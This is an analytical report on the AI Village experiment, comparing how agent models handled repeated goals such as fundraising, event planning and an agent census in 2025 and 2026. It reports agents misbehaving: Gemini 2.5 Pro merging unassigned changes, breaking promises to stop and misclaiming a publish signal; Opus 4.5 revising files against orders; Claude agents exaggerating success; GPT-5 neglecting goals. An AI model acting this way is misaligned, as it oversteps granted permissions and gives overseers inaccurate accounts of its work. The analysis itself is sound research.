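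This continued the habit that led GPT-5 to make a scoresheet and file fingerprints in 2025. Other GPT agents shared it. AI Village reports that in January 2026, when the goal was to elect a leader, all the GPT agents went off to run an infrastructure team for the election. The habit therefore looks stable across a year of different tools and teammates, although GPT-5 now spent its time certifying another agent's work.

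GPT-5's goal that summer was to be the village prankster without destroying anything of value. It built a "Surprise Lab" of small visual effects that other agents could add to their web pages and easily remove. The bigger surprises had to wait until certain pages, which GPT-5 called gates, went live. Those pages stayed offline for weeks because of GitLab's error page and because the agents had used up their allowance of publishing time. GPT-5 checked them hundreds of times and posted the results. When Binksmith nudged it, GPT-5 conceded that silent watching "may undershoot actual surprise".

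GPT-5 did better when it made jokes out of its records. Chapter 2397 failed to load for weeks, so GPT-5 made a page called "2397 Bingo" and offered prizes to whoever first saw the chapter appear. It also set riddles based on file sizes, and other agents played them. Outside the pranks, its care with detail was useful when somebody needed it, as when GPT-5 wrote tests for a shared tool and fixed the tool's automatic checks.

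GPT-5 kept waiting after the goal ended on 9 November. It had a procedure for logging in to Gmail, which it called "Dual-Gate", and was waiting for the first gate to appear. On the afternoon of 20 November it started five sessions within 40 minutes, all labelled "Win Dual-Gate; publish TRIPLE_OK; start polling". In 2025 it had kept playing Minesweeper without winning, for two weeks according to AI Digest. Both times it repeated a step that had already failed, but in Minesweeper the obstacle was how it read the board, while GitLab had a real fault.

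Other agents waited too. AI Digest's *DeepSeek News Wire* describes how DeepSeek-V3.2 wrote programs to react within five seconds of GPT-5 posting a certain link, which GPT-5 never posted. According to Kozobarich, Sage added its automatic reminders because agents were stopping too soon, with Claude Sonnet 4.5 once quitting 80 minutes early. Reminders are less likely to help an agent like GPT-5, which was busy checking rather than idle in the ordinary sense.

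### Who went quiet

Gemini sent 30.2 messages an hour in one of AI Digest's charts and 1.6 in another, while GPT-5 sent 8.1 and 1.0. The charts cover different periods and different groups of agents, so the lower rates may not mean that either agent became quieter.

The higher figures come from the chart on o3's page at AI Digest. It includes models from GPT-4o to Opus 4.5 but not DeepSeek-V3.2 or GPT-5.2, so it covers April to November 2025. The lower figures come from a chart that covers only #rest, the room for the less capable agents. This chart includes Claude Opus 4.7, which joined in April 2026, but not Gemini 3 Pro, which left in March, or any model known to have joined from late July onward. It probably covers part of spring and early summer 2026.

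A third chart, on the Claude Opus 5 page at AI Digest, covers the whole Village. It includes GPT-6 Luna, which arrived in September, but not Claude Fable 5.2 or Gemini 4 Carbon, which were in the Village in November. Most of the time it covers must therefore fall in the period of individual goals, from July to early November. Six models appear in all three charts.

| Messages per hour | April to November 2025 | #rest, around spring 2026 | July to early November 2026 |
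|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 30.2 | 1.6 | 10.2 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 19.4 | 6.0 | 5.3 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 16.5 | 6.1 | 1.7 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 14.4 | 2.3 | 0.4 |
| GPT-5.1 | 9.1 | 1.6 | 3.6 |
| GPT-5 | 8.1 | 1.0 | 4.9 |

All six models posted much less in #rest than in 2025. They come from three companies and are unlikely to have become quieter independently, so the cause was probably something they shared, such as the scaffold, the goals or the number of agents in the room. The 16 agents in #rest together posted about 87 messages an hour, and the four agents of June 2025 would have posted about 83 at their 2025 rates. The similar totals fit the idea that agents post less when more of them share the chat, but two totals are hardly enough to establish it.

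Gemini's silence in #rest also didn't last. It had sent 43,181 messages by November 2026. At 30.2 an hour, it sent about 15,000 of those in its first 500 hours, in 2025. It sent the remaining 28,000 or so at about 18 an hour, so the rate of 1.6 an hour comes from an unusually quiet period. By the same calculation, GPT-5 has sent about 3 messages an hour since November 2025. Both agents became quieter, but Gemini much less than the fall from 30.2 to 1.6 suggests.

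The goals of GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro can explain why they sent more messages again in the summer. Gemini was pasting chapters into the chat, and GPT-5 was posting certificates for them. Opus 4.8, the publisher, sent 9.6 messages an hour, while GPT-6 Astra sent 0.9 over the same period. Some of that difference must come from the work each agent had to do, so it is poor evidence that newer models naturally send fewer messages.

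### Requests from other agents

AI Digest's counts of requests between agents give some idea of how reliable GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro were as teammates. The last column below is the share of requests an agent carried out divided by the share it agreed to, assuming that agents carried out only requests they had agreed to.

| Agent | Requests received | Agreed | Carried out | Carried out, as a share of those agreed |
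|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 116 | 90% | 62% | 69% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 450 | 96% | 88% | 92% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 263 | 96% | 90% | 94% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 332 | 97% | 90% | 93% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 36 | 64% | 58% | 91% |

GPT-5 and Opus 5 carried out similar shares of the requests they received. Opus 5 turned down or ignored about a third and did nearly everything it agreed to, while GPT-5 agreed to nine in ten but left almost a third of those undone. GPT-5's lack of follow-through fits an agent that neglected its goals to maintain records. Opus 5 received only 36 requests, which is too few for a close comparison.

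Gemini 2.5 Pro's 88% is about the same as the rate for Gemini 3.1 Pro, which has far fewer failures on record, so willingness to do what others ask evidently doesn't depend much on competence. The counts are undated, so they can't show whether either older agent became more dependable between 2025 and 2026. They also leave out what an agent does without being asked, which was Gemini 2.5 Pro's main problem in November.

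### The agent census

On 11 November 2026 Sage gave all the agents the joint goal of taking a census of the world's AI agents and mapping it live. Each entry needed proof that the agent had been active since 1 November, and agents couldn't review entries they had found themselves. GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.2 led the project together, with Gemini 4 Carbon to break ties. The agents proposed changes to the shared files as merge requests, which only certain agents had permission to accept.

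Gemini 2.5 Pro began with four consecutive failed merge requests, which blocked the team. The leaders then required it to pair with Gemini 4 Argon. Later, as "deployment writer", it could merge a change only when a leader explicitly authorised that exact version. It merged changes that nobody had assigned to it and approved one after checking three of its twelve items.

Astra ordered Gemini to stop several times, and each time Gemini promised "disciplined, silent inaction". It then announced that it had received the signal to publish, but the leaders had given that signal to another agent. On 20 November it started five sessions within an hour, each labelled as a proactive review of merge requests. In its memory, Gemini describes the early failures as the "true beginning of my engineering career".

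Few goals in 2025 had given agents formal permissions, so nobody can tell whether Gemini would have overstepped them then. Its fault reports were more like its earlier behaviour. It told the others that the map's search and filters were "completely broken", then admitted that its testing method was flawed. GPT-5 reviewed entries under Fable 5.2 and proposed a program to automate the reviews. This was its usual habit, but this time it suited the project.

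Newer agents made similar mistakes. According to AI Digest, Opus 4.5 submitted revisions when the leaders had asked everyone only to read, and it admitted rounding some of its timestamps by hand. DeepSeek-V3.2 kept posting that it was monitoring the project. Both leaders asked it to stop, but it posted eight more such messages after the second request.

Even Opus 5, which had joined in July, twice planned its next step from outdated notes. Both times, the leaders' signal had arrived while it was consolidating its memory. It then wrote itself a rule to check the time, the shared files and the last ten or so chat events before claiming any work. Such a rule can fail, as Opus 4.7 had found with its duplicate messages in May, but it was more practical than Gemini's promise to be silent, which didn't help Gemini recognise whose signal it had seen.

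The other agents' profiles and memories record the leaders' orders more fully than the leaders' own work. They suggest that the two leaders managed agents' time differently, or at least that the rules changed. On 13 November, Opus 4.5 noted an instruction from Astra to stop checking for updates and "wait quietly for direct assignment". By 24 November, Fable 5.2 was the sole leader, and Opus 5's notes listed action as the default. Agents could look for unclaimed work, announce that they were taking it and offer to give it up if another agent already had it. Under that rule, some of Gemini's unassigned reviews would have been acceptable if it had claimed them first.

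Merging remained restricted. Opus 5 listed five agents with permission to change the main copy of the files: Astra, which was no longer a leader, Opus 5 itself, and Opus 4.8, 4.7 and 4.5. Neither GPT-5 nor Gemini 2.5 Pro was on the list, though Opus 4.5, which was, had joined only three months after GPT-5.

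## Two goals repeated in 2026, and how much the models explain

On 2 April 2026, a year to the day after the Village opened, Binksmith gave the agents the Village's first goal again, which was to choose a charity together and raise as much money as they could. In June, Sage had a group of agents organise a public event, as the agents of 2025 had done. The models were much newer both times, but the agents raised $510, compared with $1,984 in 2025, and 15 people came to their event, compared with 23.

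### The second fundraiser

Binksmith tried to make the two campaigns comparable. AI Digest's *Choose a charity and raise as much money as you can* (2026) reproduces his opening message, in which he excluded the agents in #rest because the first campaign had only four. He also moved Claude Sonnet 4.6 into #best, which brought that room to four agents.

| | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Agents at the start | GPT-4o, o1, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3.7 Sonnet | Claude Opus 4.6, Claude Sonnet 4.6, GPT-5.4, Gemini 3.1 Pro |
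| Later changes | GPT-4.1, o3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro replaced three of them | Claude Opus 4.7 and Kimi K2.6 joined near the end |
| Number of agents | 4 | 4, then 6 |
| Period | 38 days | 23 days |
| Running hours | 66 | 93 |
| Human access to the chat | Open to all viewers | Sage staff only |
| Contacting strangers | No approval needed | Forbidden, then allowed with Sage's approval from 14 April |
| Charity | Helen Keller International and the Malaria Consortium | Doctors Without Borders |
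| Donors | 26 | 17 |
| Money raised | $1,984 | $510 |
| Money per running hour | $30.06 | $5.48 |
| Main work | Two donation pages, a popular Twitter account, a press release, a forum post, images | A 29-page website, two videos, two games, a quiz, a poem, guides for donors |

The running hours come from AI Digest, whose count for 2026 looks high. The campaign covered 17 weekdays, and the Village normally ran four hours a day that spring, which would total 68 hours. At that total, the agents would have raised $7.50 an hour, still only a quarter of the 2025 rate.

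Most of the fall in the total came from smaller gifts. The number of donors dropped by about a third, while the average gift dropped by more than half, from $76 to $30. If the 17 donors of 2026 had given $76 each, the total would have been about $1,300. Agents can persuade people to give, but they have much less influence over how much a donor can spare.

The two campaigns were also fairly close after two weeks. The agents had raised about $400 by then in 2025 and $300 in 2026, though the 2026 group had worked roughly twice as many hours. Most of the gap between the final totals comes from the third week of the 2025 campaign, when donations jumped.

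Tekofsky attributes the fall mainly to a smaller audience. Viewers had been the main source of donations in 2025, and fewer of them were excited about the second campaign. They could no longer talk to the agents, and a fundraiser run by AI was less novel once people were using agents at work. The names and messages of the 2025 donors fit this explanation, but Tekofsky gives no viewer numbers for either year.

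Sage's rules made it harder to find donors outside that audience. Gemini 3.1 Pro (2026), in *$205 Raised for Doctors Without Borders*, quoted a directive from Binksmith that began "No unsolicited outreach to humans", and which also covered posting on some websites. On 14 April he gave the agents a tool for requesting approval. A bug lost all the requests they made that day, and Tekofsky fixed it the next. (The same post describes Gemini as one of 12 agents running the campaign, but it probably counted the agents in #rest, who weren't taking part.)

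The agents also made poor choices of their own. According to Tekofsky, they promoted the fundraiser mostly to other AIs, which were unlikely to have any money. They had just spent a week on social networks for agents and carried on in the same way. On ClawPrint, a small blogging site for agents with 37 writers, Claude Opus wrote 187,270 of the 187,460 comments.

Kozobarich noticed that the agents worried people wouldn't trust a campaign run by AI, so they put more effort into proving that the donation link was genuine than into reaching potential donors. She accepts that the rules made outreach difficult, but thinks the agents neglected the outreach they could still do. Opus 4.7, which joined late, wrote 33 posts, mostly about verification and its own mistakes.

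For the first 12 days the agents also had the wrong target. They had seen a figure of $232 for the first campaign and celebrated when they passed it. Binksmith told them the real total on 14 April, and Tekofsky urged them the next day to do more than post links. According to AI Digest, they then produced most of the work listed in the table but raised only another $210 in the remaining ten days. Some slowing was likely, since early donors are usually the easiest to win, but building a lot more didn't bring in money any faster.

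The amounts raised are very weak evidence of whether the newer models were more capable. The work they produced is better evidence, because the 2025 agents struggled to share a document with each other, whereas the newer group built websites and games that worked. Tekofsky says the 2025 models were "obviously not" better at fundraising. That seems right for making campaign material, but neither campaign tested which models would persuade more strangers to donate.

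Even the amount of work is a measure to use with care. *Open-World Evaluations for Measuring Frontier AI Capabilities* (2026) surveys long tests of AI on realistic tasks, including the Village. In another of these tests, GPT-5.3 Codex, a coding model from OpenAI, worked alone for 25 hours and wrote 35,000 lines of code for a design tool. The paper notes that the report on that run doesn't seriously examine what the finished tool can do. Similarly, nobody has reported how many people read the 29 campaign pages.

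### The second event

On 8 June 2026 Tekofsky asked four agents in #best to organise an in-person event in San Francisco. They had more help than their predecessors, according to AI Digest's *Organise an event!* (2026). Larissa Schiavo, who had hosted the 2025 reading as a volunteer, worked with them for a week and could spend $1,000 on their behalf.

| | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Agents | Four at a time, latterly Claude Opus 4, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, o3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro | Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.5 Flash and Kimi K2.6, with Claude Fable 5 from the second day |
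| Time | 33 days, 48 running hours | 6 days, 36 running hours |
| Budget | None | $1,000 |
| Venue | A public park, after Binksmith ended the search for a room | A hired venue, one of two that Schiavo offered |
| Publicity | The agents' Twitter account and a sign-up form | A page for replies and AI Digest's newsletter |
| Help from people | Viewers taught the agents to share the form; staff arranged a livestream; Schiavo volunteered as host the day before | Schiavo signed the rental agreement, shopped, had the posters printed and tested the equipment |
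| Sign-ups | 8 two days before | Over 70 |
| Attendance | 23 | 15 |

Schiavo offered the 2026 group two venues, and they had picked one by the afternoon of the first day. The agents of 2025 searched for weeks without finding one, but because the 2026 group didn't have to search, the comparison isn't evidence that newer models are better at finding venues. Giving the agents the $1,000 and letting them look for a venue themselves would have been more informative.

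Attendance is also a poor way to compare the models. In 2026, AI Digest's newsletter went out on the first night, and 37 people had signed up by the next day. Only about one in five of the people who eventually signed up came. In 2025, more people came than had signed up two days before the event, and Schiavo knew most of them. The newsletter and Schiavo's friends therefore probably affected attendance as much as the agents did.

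The preparations are better evidence. In 2025, Schiavo received faulty slides at the last minute. In 2026, Opus 4.8 caught a wrong venue address before it appeared on every flyer. Fable 5 went through the material as "Sam", an imaginary guest who was shy and non-technical. It found a wrong schedule, a broken web page and an activity that would leave guests stuck if the software failed. The agents fixed all three the same day.

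Fable 5 also built a web app for the event. Schiavo tested it at the venue the day before, and it worked from phone to database. The agents of 2025 had nobody to run such a test, but the 2026 agents did much of the work of finding and fixing their mistakes before guests saw them, which is a clear improvement.

The agents did less well on the night. Opus 4.8 was consolidating its memory when its cue came, so it answered 69 seconds late. Kimi K2.6 went silent twice, and later said that memory consolidation had caused one of these silences. When a guest held a coat hanger up to the camera, Gemini 3.5 Flash called it a utility knife, GPT-5.5 thought it was cloth or a strap, and Opus 4.8 saw a blank white rectangle. Fable 5 missed the event because Anthropic had suspended access to it after an export control directive from the US government.

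### Human help

Help from people explains much of the money and attendance in both years, but less of the change in how agents worked. In most goals, newer agents had less help than older ones. If the older models needed viewers' help to make progress and the newer ones did not, the comparison understates the improvement. Tekofsky points to two results from the months after the chat closed that she considers almost fully autonomous, the survey with 39 participants and the newsletter with 98 subscribers.

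But closing the chat also removed the distractions that viewers had caused. A newer agent may stay on its goal simply because fewer people are trying to lead it away.

The agents also still received some human help. During the 2026 fraundraiser, a supporter called Minuteandone told GPT-5.4 that it could open a YouTube channel, which the agent had assumed was impossible. Minuteandone also reported cut-off links, suggested making a game and pointed out that the campaign's thank-you letters were misleading because the agents hadn't written them. AI Digest compares Minuteandone to a quality assurance department. The agents acted on the reports quickly, but they relied on a human to notice the problems, even though the campaign was described as autonomous.

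### The scaffold

A scaffold can hide what a model can do. Tekofsky lists this among the Village's limitations and gives the example of an agent that could send email through a direct software connection but struggles with Gmail's buttons. The Village gives every agent a general set of tools, and a set designed for one task would probably work better for that task.

Sage tested this by adding a second Claude Opus 4.5 in January 2026. The copy used a scaffold based on Claude Code, Anthropic's tool for coding agents, while the original used the Village's own scaffold. Over four months, the organisers noticed no major difference in competence between the two. Binksmith concludes that the Village's scaffold is unlikely to hold models back much compared with the best general-purpose alternatives.

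The trial is useful because the model stayed the same, which is rare for comparisons in the Village. But it covered one model, with one copy in each scaffold, and the result is an impression rather than a score, so the staff could easily have missed a small difference. The copy's scaffold also affected how other agents treated it. During the sabotage game in March, the others voted the copy out because of a technical failure. Kozobarich reports that a staff member explained the failure the next day, but the agents let the vote stand, and one recorded that the copy had been "falsely claiming platform issues".

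The trial also doesn't measure how much the Village's scaffold had improved since 2025. By June 2026, the standing prompt included a reminder of the current goal, which it had lacked when the agents were planning their first event. Such a reminder would help almost any model stay on its task.

Putting a goal in the prompt isn't enough by itself to make an agent act on it, though. According to AI Digest, each agent also sees its individual goal in its prompt. Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2 still lost sight of theirs.

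However, a change of tools can have a large effect within hours. On 10 June 2026, Binksmith gave the agents access to Cloudflare, a web hosting service, so that they could build sites that store what visitors send. Until then they had mostly published fixed pages. According to AI Digest's machine-written account, the agents in #rest had 13 services online in under 90 minutes, including a guestbook. The models were the same as the day before, but if a new one had joined that morning, people might well have attributed the change to it.

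Binksmith prefers general tools partly because they make the results easier to interpret. He cites Pokémon, for which developers have built tools that read the game's state for the model. A model does far better with these tools, but then it's hard to tell how much of the work the programmer did.

### Clicking and reading screens

Many failures in 2025 began with a misplaced click. Tekofsky says using graphical interfaces is a weak point for agents, particularly the models of early 2025, and expects those that struggle with it to do better on tasks they can complete by typing. Gemini 2.5 Pro's web serial supports this expectation.

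Much of the work in 2026 required little clicking. The agents kept their projects on GitHub and used typed commands to publish websites, including one with 29 pages. The first fundraiser depended on Gmail, Google Drive and donation forms, which all require accurate clicking. Some of the difference in output therefore comes from the kind of work the agents were doing.

This explanation only partly competes with the idea that the models improved. Clicking accurately and reading a screen are abilities of the model, and a newer agent that has them is better at computer work. Choosing to type a command when a button won't respond is also a sign of better judgement, at least when nobody has suggested it. The two explanations would fully compete only if the organisers had changed the tools and the models had stayed as bad at clicking as before.

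Poor vision also can't account for most of the bad decisions in 2026, because the agents made most of their strategic mistakes while working with text they could read well. Claude Opus, for example, had no trouble posting on ClawPrint but posted far too much. Even the newest agents could still misread an image badly, as the coat hanger shows.

### Misleading and helpful teammates

Tekofsky warns that the best agents may be more capable alone than they appear in the group. A model that joins after a disruptive agent such as o3 has left will look better for reasons unrelated to its own ability.

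Tekofsky says Sage has run "a few experiments" in which it gave a Village goal to a single agent, and that the lone agents were typically about as effective as the whole Village. She doesn't name the models or goals, or say how the organisers judged effectiveness, so this is weak evidence. If it holds, the growth from four agents to 27 explains little of what the later group achieved, and duplicated work, distraction and coordination cancel out most of the benefit of having more agents.

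The repeat of the gaming week, by contrast, suggested that agents benefit from having other agents around. Both findings could be true if agents' helpful and harmful influences on each other roughly cancel out over a longer goal. Duplicated work was still common in 2026. When Schiavo asked for a one-page guide for her helpers, Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.5 Flash each made one, and AI Digest writes that such duplication happened several times that day.

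Newer agents could still adopt a false belief together. They kept the $232 target until Binksmith corrected it, although the true figure was on AI Digest's public website. This error was less serious than the contact list, because the agents had misunderstood a real number rather than invented people. They accepted the correction immediately, though the agents of 2025 had eventually believed Binksmith too.

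Kozobarich expects individual agents to make fewer mistakes as models hallucinate less and use tools more reliably. She doubts that these improvements alone will fix problems that arise between agents, such as treating agreement as evidence or producing records that nobody reads.

The vote against the Claude Code copy supports her view, because the agents kept their decision even though they had the correct explanation. Agents also helped Gemini 2.5 Pro test its belief in an adversary, which is evidence against her view, though they did so only after Sage asked them to.

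### Accumulated memory

When old and new agents are compared in the same week, the older model has almost always been in the Village longer, so its notes contain more old tasks, grudges and mistaken theories. This makes the newer model look better than it is if the notes hurt the older model's performance, and worse than it is if they help.

The Village has come closest to separating the effects of model and memory by running a second Opus 4.5. The second copy presumably built up its own notes, yet after four months the organisers still found the two about equally competent. This suggests that copies of a model don't always diverge much when their memories differ. But neither copy is known to have formed a belief as persistent as Gemini's, so the trial can't show whether a fresh Gemini 2.5 Pro would have formed one.

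The agents in the two fundraisers also started with different memories. The original four had almost no notes in April 2025. The 2026 agents had been in the Village for two to eight weeks and had picked up the habit of posting for other agents during earlier goals. An Opus 4.6 with no notes might have looked for human donors sooner, or it might have chosen the same websites anyway.

Fable 5 joined the day after the event planning began and found faults that the other agents had missed in their own material. That may be because it was a stronger model, but a newcomer who hasn't written the instructions is also better placed to notice that they make no sense.

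Long memories don't seem to have helped the older agents much. Kozobarich reports that agents write down their lessons and later have to learn them again, and that they write guides for newcomers but don't point the newcomers to them. She compares this with the TerraLingua study, in which agents in a simulated world could leave written artefacts for others. The artefacts made knowledge more stable only when later agents read and changed them. An agent's time in the Village therefore can't simply count as experience, as a human employee's time in a job might.

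### The model itself

The best evidence that the model made a difference comes from agents that worked on the same goal at the same time with similar tools. Claude 3.7 Sonnet set up a donation page in April 2025 when Claude 3.5 Sonnet couldn't, and Opus 4.5 produced more than 3.7 Sonnet in December 2025. Both comparisons have problems, but audience, chat rules and running hours can't explain the differences, because they were the same for both agents.

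The second fundraiser could have provided a larger comparison of this kind. While the four newest agents raised money, the agents in #rest played a role-playing game they had built. Sage could have asked some of them to run their own campaign during the same weeks and under the same rules. The two groups would have competed for a small pool of donors, but their choices and work would have been much easier to compare. Sage keeps the memories of retired agents, so it could also bring some of them back if the companies still offer their models.

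Kokotajlo's original argument depends on this sort of comparison. *My pitch for the AI Village* illustrates a qualitative benchmark with a chart of pictures from the image generator Midjourney. A new version of an image generator can receive the same prompt as the old one, and anyone can see which picture is better. The Village can repeat the wording of a goal, but its audience is no longer that of 2025, and a repeated fundraiser can't be the first one run by AIs.

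### Do model families have their own failings?

Tekofsky's review of 2025 describes a typical fault in each company's agents. OpenAI's agents abandon their goals to work on spreadsheets or infrastructure, Gemini agents assume that working systems are broken, and Claude agents exaggerate their achievements. If these traits are real, some apparent differences between older and newer models could come from a change of company, for example when Gemini 2.5 Pro replaced Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

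Her review covers 19 models, including eight from OpenAI, seven from Anthropic and two from Google. Nearly all had a single instance, so each family's trait is based on only a few agents. Later agents and a closer look at the earlier ones provide both more support for these traits and some exceptions.

| Company and trait | Agents that fit | Exceptions in the family | Agents from other companies that fit |
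|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI: spreadsheets and records instead of the goal | o3, GPT-5, GPT-5.2 | GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, GPT-5.5 | DeepSeek-V3.2, partly Gemini 3 Pro |
| Google: assuming systems are broken | Gemini 2.5 Pro, Gemini 3 Pro | Mostly Gemini 3.1 Pro | o3, Claude Opus 4.1 |
| Anthropic: exaggerated success | Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Opus 4, Opus 4.1, Sonnet 4.5, Haiku 4.5 | Partly Claude Opus 4.7 | GPT-5, Gemini 3.1 Pro |

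The spreadsheet trait fits several OpenAI models across more than a year, but not all of them. GPT-4o slept, GPT-4.1 flooded the chat, and GPT-5.5 did about twenty pieces of useful work for the 2026 event on its first day. DeepSeek-V3.2, from another company, "built infrastructure and then waited beside it", according to AI Digest's machine-written profile. AI Digest also describes Gemini 3 Pro as building infrastructure that nobody had asked for but everyone ended up needing.

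Agents in general may drift towards procedure, in which case o3 and GPT-5 could be extreme examples. Kozobarich describes an experiment by the political scientist Andy Hall, in which agents wrote a constitution to guide their policy recommendations. The constitution grew from 200 words to nearly 10,000, and the agents spent more time debating the process than making policy.

Google's trait started with only two agents, and the second showed it much more mildly than the first. Gemini 3.1 Pro mostly breaks the pattern, though it did once mistake an alarming code change for sabotage. AI Digest calls it a "tireless implementer" and the agent most likely to report a victory a little early, which is the fault Tekofsky attributes to Claude. The tests of Gemma and Gemini models outside the Village concerned despairing language, not false fault reports.

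Five of the seven Claude models in Tekofsky's list made exaggerated claims, so exaggeration is the trait with the broadest support inside the Village. But the Claude agents also sent nearly all the outreach emails and reported on far more of their own work, which gave them more chances to exaggerate. Opus 4.7 behaved differently during the 2026 fundraiser, when it publicly retracted its own statements several times, though it had still made them. One of its headlines read "Third retraction in four days. Same failure mode".

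The labels have also changed over time. In her comparison of the two fundraisers, Tekofsky describes the Sonnets as marketing geniuses, the GPTs as sleepers who fail on social media, and the Geminis as having gone from tortured artist to conspiracy theorist. She presents these as patterns she saw, not as measurements. But if a family's trait can change from despair to conspiracy theories, nearly any odd behaviour by the next Gemini could count as confirmation. A fairer test would be to name the trait before a new model joins and then count how often it appears.

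### Studies of the released data

Researchers can now do some of this counting themselves. In a small example on AI Digest's page for the dataset, Claude agents have said "genuinely" 2.3 times as often as all the other agents combined. The count doesn't adjust for how much each agent talks or how many Claude agents there are, and agents can pick up words from each other in the chat. But it shows that researchers could measure a model family's habit across many instances without relying on impressions of an agent's character.

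AI Digest's *Interactive AI explainers*, the project's homepage, lists a guest post on Gemini 2.5 Pro as a "natural case study of compounding misalignment" and a piece on persuasion by DeepSeek-V3.2 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Both titles concern individual agents, and neither mentions a comparison between model generations. AI Digest also offers grants of $1,000 to $6,000 for further analyses of the data.

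Binksmith would like to know how cooperative agents have been over time and which ones overstate their success most often. Answering the second question would test the Claude trait directly, if the researcher checks each claim against the screenshots and calculates false claims as a share of all claims. A raw count would again make the most talkative agents look like the least truthful.

A researcher could also use the dated log of scaffold changes to measure what share of their time GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro spent on the assigned goal in the weeks before and after each change. If both agents improved when Sage added the goal reminder, some of the improvement credited to newer models should be credited to the scaffold. The goals often changed in the same weeks, so the researcher would need to examine several scaffold changes before drawing a conclusion.
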